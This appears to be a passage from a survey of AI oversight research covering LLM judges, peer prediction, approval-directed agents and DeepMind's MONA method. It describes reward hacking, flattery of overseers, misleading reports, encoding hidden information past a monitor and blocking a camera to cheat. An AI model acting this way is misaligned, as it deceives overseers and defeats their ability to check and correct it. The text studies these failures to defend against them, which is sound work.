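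Comparing the judge with people is a better test. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4. When GPT-4 disagreed with the people, it tended to prefer the related model's answer. Its rate of errors in that model's favour was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against it. Correcting its judgments using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. People have their own preferences about style, though, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

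The judges apparently didn't recognise their own students' answers, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. But a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A developer therefore can't rule out the bias by asking the judge whether it knows who wrote an answer. Using a judge from another company is safer, but it doesn't help if both models learned the same mistake.

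### Peer prediction between models

Instead of asking a judge which answer is better, a developer can test whether an answer contains information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to do this. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target), then sees a second model's answer (the source) and estimates it again. The source earns

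log P(target | source) − log P(target).

The source earns log 2, or 0.69, if it raises the expert's probability from 20% to 40%, and loses the same amount if it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. The models take turns in each role, and the scores are averages over many combinations.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, since it only has to detect that one answer helps it predict another. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can help with predicting an ignorant one, but not the other way round. For example, a student who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other students went wrong.

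They tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters that had previously been trained to deceive. They ranked answers by peer-prediction score and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

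The theory behind the method makes honesty an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs. It also promises that no equilibrium pays more, which is better than most agreement games can offer, though training could still settle on a worse one. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for models with different priors, which requires enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. The number needed of each is at least

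(16*K*/*ε*) log(*K*/*ε* + *A*/*δ*),

where *K* measures how much beliefs can vary, *ε* is the most that a model could gain by lying, *A* is the number of possible answers and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four options, with *K* at 2, *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The truthfulness training used four copies of a single Llama model as participants. Its success is evidence that the method can work without the guarantee, but copies of one model are also likely to share many false beliefs.

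When most of the models share a false belief, a source that tells the truth can score lower than one that repeats the falsehood. Suppose most of them believe a medical myth, and the expert gives a 60% chance that the target will repeat it. A source that also repeats the myth might raise this to 80% and gain 0.29. A source that gives the correct answer might lower it to 50% and lose 0.18. The truthful source would do better by adding that most people believe the myth, since that helps the expert predict the target. But a system that accepts only short answers doesn't allow this, and the expert has to be capable of using the hint.

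### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for consistency across a whole set of questions instead of comparing several models' answers to a single question. Its method, internal coherence maximization, tries to find a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from the others.

1. The model labels every example, for instance as true or false.
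2. The program resolves contradictions, such as two incompatible claims that both have the label "true", by choosing the most probable consistent combination.
3. It divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the others, and the copy then relabels that group.
4. It resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels and repeats the process.

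Suppose a model has labelled 99 arithmetic solutions correctly and one incorrectly. A copy trained on the 99 correct ones will probably change the remaining label, because it doesn't fit the pattern. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the results of fine-tuning on true labels. It attributes their success to the enormous amount of text the model has already learned from. The procedure uses no true labels, but that earlier training helps the model judge which sets of labels are plausible.

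Consistency can't guarantee that the labels are true. Swapping "true" and "false" on every example would leave the labels just as easy to predict from one another, so the method depends on the meanings the model has already learned for the two words. Medical claims labelled according to an outdated theory could also be consistent, and if the model was trained mostly on books that accepted the theory, that training would favour the same labels.

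The method also helps little when the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. A model may know enough to label arithmetic solutions without help, but it can't work out a particular customer's taste in restaurants by making its guesses consistent, so someone has to ask the customer.

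## Does approval-directed AI inherit the circularity?

A chatbot trained with RLHF doesn't necessarily aim for approval, since training only makes highly rated answers more common. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed making approval the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent in *Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

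For most decisions, nobody gives a rating. In one version of approval-directed AI, the agent predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give an action if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The imagined overseer can also have things the real one lacks, such as many assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Her judgment still limits what the agent can do. If the agent played chess, it would pass up a brilliant move that she wouldn't appreciate even after studying it.

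Because the agent uses expected ratings, the overseer's ratings have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. In Christiano's example, a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the agent thinks the overseer knows whether it is safe. If she gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

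### Predicting approval and obtaining it

RLHF adjusts a model using ratings that people actually gave, often after a few minutes. An agent that plans to obtain approval chooses actions it predicts will lead to high ratings later, so it might hide a mistake until after its review. An approval-directed agent chooses an action by predicting how the overseer would rate the action itself, and she would presumably rate hiding the mistake badly.

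Christiano illustrates the difference with an example in which flattery puts the overseer in a good mood and raises all her ratings by 0.2. But in either mood, she rates an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one.

| Overseer's mood | Rating of honest answer | Rating of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not flattered | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Flattered | 0.9 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises the rating it receives will flatter the overseer, because a flattering answer gets 0.8 from an overseer it has flattered, while an honest answer gets 0.7 from one it hasn't. An approval-directed agent compares the two answers within each row, so it chooses the honest one, which is rated higher in both rows.

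This protection is weaker if flattery changes which answer she prefers. Suppose the bottom row were 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that she will be in the flattered mood when she rates, the honest answer's expected advantage is

0.1(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p* = 0.1 − 0.4*p*.

Once *p* exceeds 25%, the agent flatters her, which makes its own prediction come true, much as forecasts of a bank run can cause one. Christiano accepts that this can happen and suggests two defences. Developers can limit the agent to actions too small to contain a whole plan for taking control of its ratings, and they can define approval as the rating the overseer would give if the agent hadn't taken the action.

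### The argument for inheritance

The case that approval-directed agents inherit the circularity of self-judged forecasts has four premises.

1. The agent's choice depends on the approval it predicts.
2. What the agent, or systems like it, tell the overseer shapes her approval.
3. Approval shaped in this way is weak evidence that an action is good.
4. Choosing actions by such approval favours those that win approval without deserving it.

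The first is true by definition. The others depend on how developers build and supervise the agent, and are much easier to avoid in the definition of an approval-directed agent than in a working system.

### When the agent mispredicts its overseer

Even an agent with an incorruptible overseer acts on a prediction that can be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system trained to predict people might generalise badly from their choices. As Christiano summarises the objection, the system might model people as approving of whatever maximises some quantity, but get that quantity slightly wrong. It could then predict approval for an action that kills its users, because the action scores highly on the mistaken quantity.

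Christiano is unconvinced, because a person would find that prediction comically bad, and even a rough model of people should be enough to tell that they don't generally endorse actions that kill them. He thinks the real question is how hard it would be for an AI to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. An agent that noticed could ask the overseer, as long as she approves of being asked. He also suggests that when the stakes are high, she should sometimes make the agent consult her even if it already knows what she wants, so that it will also ask when it wrongly thinks it does.

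That reply is good for obviously terrible actions but less reassuring for a complicated investment plan, which the overseer might reject for a reason the agent has never seen her use. Ryan Carey, another researcher, pointed out that an agent searching for the highest predicted rating will tend to find actions unlike what people normally do, where the predictions are least reliable. These failures would be serious, but they come from prediction error rather than circularity, because the overseer's actual opinion of the plan never changes.

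### Whether the agent shapes the approval

If the agent predicts the rating an overseer would give without hearing from the agent, nothing it says can affect that rating. In the earlier model of a judge who moves a share *L* of the way towards a forecast, *L* would be zero. So approval direction, as a definition, can avoid the second premise completely.

A developer still has to teach the agent what the overseer would say, and the available examples are mostly ratings from people who have read an AI's account of its actions. An overseer might rate an action 0.7 after reading the agent's description, when she would have rated it 0.3 after investigating it herself. A system trained on her ratings learns to predict 0.7. To learn to predict 0.3, it needs ratings from overseers who investigated similar actions independently, and these take a lot of work to collect. Christiano is least comfortable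 with the version that learns approval purely from examples and wouldn't want to use it when the stakes are high.

Christiano later described a more practical design. The agent normally acts without review, but with a small probability it sends a description of its proposed action to a person, who scores it from −1 to 1. The agent learns to choose actions that would score well if reviewed. A few careful reviews can influence many decisions, as with the forecasts that Abramowicz and Gooen wanted to check at random.

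Other approval-directed agents help the reviewer in this design by looking for faults in the proposal. This is part of what Christiano calls bootstrapping, the plan for supervising agents that are smarter than people. An agent can advise the overseer while she rates, help her design a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more capable successor. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes approval direction as one foundation of Christiano's research programme. Another is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a set of methods for building such agents in stages.

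Bootstrapping deliberately makes the second premise true, because "systems like it" now advise the overseer. Whether this does harm depends on the advice. An assistant that finds half of the faults she would have missed is useful. But an assistant that shares the agent's blind spots, as a copy of the same model might, finds none of those faults and could make her more confident in a bad action.

Small biases can also build up over generations. Suppose each new generation of assistants overrates a certain kind of shortcut by *d* points more than the ratings it learned from, and the overseer moves a share *L* of the way from her own view to theirs. If her own view is correct, her error *e* grows until

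*e* = *L*(*e* + *d*), which gives *e* = *Ld*/(1 − *L*).

| Share *L* of the way she moves | Eventual error in her ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1*d* |
| 0.8 | 4*d* |
| 0.95 | 19*d* |
| 1 | No limit |

In the model, an overseer who relies on her assistants for 80% of her view ends up with four times the error that a single generation adds. This estimate is pessimistic, because it assumes the assistants never teach her anything and their biases always point the same way. Still, it suggests that she should keep forming some judgments without help.

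Christiano once recommended passing advice through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" system before the overseer saw it. He dropped the idea because the smarter agents might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, and then its limitations would no longer be reassuring. He now relies more on having a second agent rebut the first. A rebuttal can work against a misleading argument, but it can't help if the first agent threatens the reviewer or takes over her computer before she consults the second.

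### Whether shaped approval is weak evidence

Information from an agent can make approval more reliable. In an aid agency where half of all projects succeed, an overseer might approve every project that the agent reports as a success. If the agent reports success for 95% of the successful projects and 20% of the failures, 83% of approved projects will have succeeded. If training pushes the agent to report success for 90% of the failures, that share falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for all projects. The overseer's approval depends equally on the agent's reports in both cases, so the third premise is true only when those reports depend more on what she will accept than on what happened.

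For some tasks, the overseer's approval is the only standard of success. If she asks the agent to choose a colour for her kitchen and wants only to like the result, the agent has chosen correctly if she likes the colour after living with it. Her verdict settles whether the choice was right, just as the Nobel committee's decision settles who wins the prize.

Most work is different. Suppose an agent reports that all 40 of a charity's water pumps are working. The overseer thinks about the report for hours and approves payment to the contractor, but 12 of the pumps are broken. She wanted working pumps rather than a report she would approve of, and she would withdraw her approval if she visited the pumps. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because nothing she has read mentions the broken ones.

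We could define approval as the rating the overseer would give if she knew everything the agent knows. This seems like the right target, but it requires what Christiano calls informed oversight, in which the overseer can find out what the agent knows about its own action. He originally suggested giving her enough time and resources to understand the agent's thoughts, or having her approve only of changes to its thinking that she can follow.

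Eliciting latent knowledge is the difficulty of getting a model to report what it knows, rather than what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues at the non-profit Alignment Research Center later made it a central research problem. In the pump example, two models could learn to answer "Is this pump working?" One reports what it knows from pressure readings that the overseer can't interpret, while the other predicts what she will conclude from a camera.

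| Pump | Camera shows | Model that reports what it knows | Model that predicts her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working pump | "Working" | "Working" |
| Broken | Broken pump | "Broken" | "Broken" |
| Broken | Old footage of a working pump | "Broken" | "Working" |

If the overseer grades the answers using the camera, she can't distinguish between the models on the first two rows. In the third, she marks the truthful answer wrong. If 2% of the training examples are like the third, the truthful model gets 98% and the other gets 100%. Removing the examples that fooled her would bring both to 100%, but she would have to know which ones they were, and she still couldn't tell which model she had. Sending people to inspect some of the pumps could help, at least until the agent works on something nobody can inspect.

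The model with the perfect score is forecasting the overseer's verdict, not reporting on the pump.

### Whether choosing by approval favours tricks

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent should become lazy rather than hostile, and the overseer should soon notice. He makes an exception for an overseer who approves of actions that conceal the problem, as the false report about the pumps does.

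Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that an agent which tries to maximise a grader's output will actively look for the grader's mistakes. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child gains from anything that fools her. An agent can exploit a grader's mistakes without tampering with a real grader. If the grade is whatever Albert Einstein would say about a plan after thinking for a while, the agent still gains by finding a plan he would misjudge.

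This objection applies to agents that aim for high ratings, as Christiano's do by definition, but not to using ratings in training, because Turner thinks a model can learn from ratings without coming to aim for them. He thinks there is about a 95% chance that we will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

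Turner concedes that the danger depends on how many actions the agent can choose from, just as the gullible judge was fooled more often when there were more answers to pick from. An agent that picks one of a few buttons is therefore fairly safe, but one that can write three paragraphs of English has an enormous number of actions to search.

Christiano partly anticipated the objection. He agreed that an agent maximising approval might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because she doesn't understand them. His answer was to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well. She would disapprove of a search for ways to fool her, so the agent wouldn't carry it out. This would solve much of the problem if it worked, but someone has to see and understand the internal steps to judge them. Christiano thought the most important open question about the proposal was probably whether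 an intelligent agent can realistically be built this way without developing goals of its own.

Rohin Shah, a researcher who later worked on one of the main experiments in this area, replied to Turner that the alternative has a similar weakness. A developer who tries to make an AI care about diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it could then pursue pictures just as effectively. Shah also thinks a grader only needs to be robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Turner answers that an agent with slightly wrong values at least isn't searching for ways to deceive itself. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from them which error would be larger in practice.

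An overseer who knows more than the agent can make the fourth premise false even if she makes mistakes. Suppose an honest action would be rated 0.7, while a trick would be rated 1 if she missed it and 0 if she caught it. The trick has the higher expected rating only if the agent thinks it has more than a 70% chance of going unnoticed. If the agent can't predict which tricks she will catch, she only needs to catch just over 30% of them to make honesty the better choice every time.

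The overseer's advantage may not last, because agents improve with training and people mostly don't. Even if she catches 99% of tricks, an agent that has learned which ones she misses can beat her by using only the other 1%. Christiano proposes improving the overseer along with the agent, and points out that she can spend days evaluating a decision that an AI made in seconds. The extra time helps most when an action is easier to check than to find, as it was for the arithmetic puzzles that a model graded itself. Her other help comes largely from AI assistants, which may share the agent's errors.

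### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that removes one kind of influence without requiring the overseer to detect tricks. The method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, not later rewards. The overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each action is likely to be. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's agents as a similar idea, which they developed into a testable method.

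Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action to increase

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *γ* is the weight on later ones. MONA keeps only *r*₁, and adds the overseer's approval of the action to it.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn reward for correctness, not coverage, so thorough and trivial tests might both earn 0.9. The program might then earn 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. With *γ* at 1, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because they lead to a total reward of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. With MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so the easier second step gives the agent no reason to write trivial ones.

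Farquhar and colleagues tested both methods on this task and two others. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash for the first two tasks and a simple program for the third. Within each task, the two methods had the same rewards and supervision.

| Task | Trick learned in ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Tests so simple that a useless program passes | Lower reward, but better programs on independent tests |
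| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hints about nationality in the summary's tone | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | One box in the hole |

In one programming problem, the agent had to remove consecutive duplicates from a list. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that used only an empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. In the loan task, the agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything.

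The researchers later found that in one loan experiment they had accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it hid the information anyway. They suspect that earlier safety training had taught it not to mention nationality, so it probably wasn't responding to the monitor. MONA still prevented the hiding, and the comparison between the two training methods doesn't depend on why the model did it.

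Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control the situations or rewards that come after its current action, so it isn't rewarded for using one action to corrupt the judgment of a later one. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by convincing a rater that the action will turn out well. This kind of influence includes sycophancy, which the paper says MONA can't solve. Much of RLHF also works one answer at a time, so it already has some of the same protection.

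The size of each step matters for the same reason. If a single action can contain an entire trick, there is no later reward to remove. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### The cost in performance

In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The MONA agent did roughly as well as it could without using nationality, so it scored lower than the other agent, as intended. In other tasks, a MONA agent could miss good strategies because the overseer fails to recognise them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to top players but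 turned out to be brilliant, and a MONA agent would probably never learn it.

Developers can compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the box task, longer planning made hacking more likely, but it also helped the agent succeed when the approval was noisy. Even when the approval was very noisy, the agent performed well without hacking at some planning length. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought the possible harm was still too limited to justify the method's drawbacks.

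### Approval based on outcomes

MONA also requires the overseer to judge an action before seeing its results. In another version of the loan experiment, a summary's approval instead depended on the quality of the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to convey nationality, this time through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy used that information. People can make the same mistake without AI. A company that keeps any network change followed by fewer alarms may keep one that disabled the alarm.

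This conflicts with the advice drawn from the shopping experiments, where raters gave more accurate ratings after learning what the customer had bought. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and prefer foresight for very capable future systems, combined with other methods for handling misleading answers. The better choice probably depends on what the agent can affect. A shopping chatbot can mislead a customer about a television but can't change the television's features, so hindsight is safe and useful. An agent that runs a company's accounts might be able to change the figures the overseer later uses to judge it.

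The paper is less consistent about prediction markets. It first lists them among the good ways to produce approval, then warns that they could bring the trick back. Traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone that the reward is undeserved. The overseer would then approve the summary because of an accurate forecast. Traders asked "Will this summary lead to a high score?" would include the effect of the trick in their forecasts. Asking them "Would an auditor who knew how the decision was made approve of it?" would instead give them a reason to expose the trick, provided that an auditor sometimes checks.

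### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the box task, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved well, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with approval learned by a program. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour and the chance that it was part of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two chances.

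| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm what the original experiment found but don't replicate it. The third row comes from a small pilot whose best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings in the pilot had only one run.

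An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the fact that it didn't hack in the pilot is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath makes the same point and suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. A more informative experiment would train the agent until it completed the task about as often as it does with exact approval, then count how often it blocked the camera.
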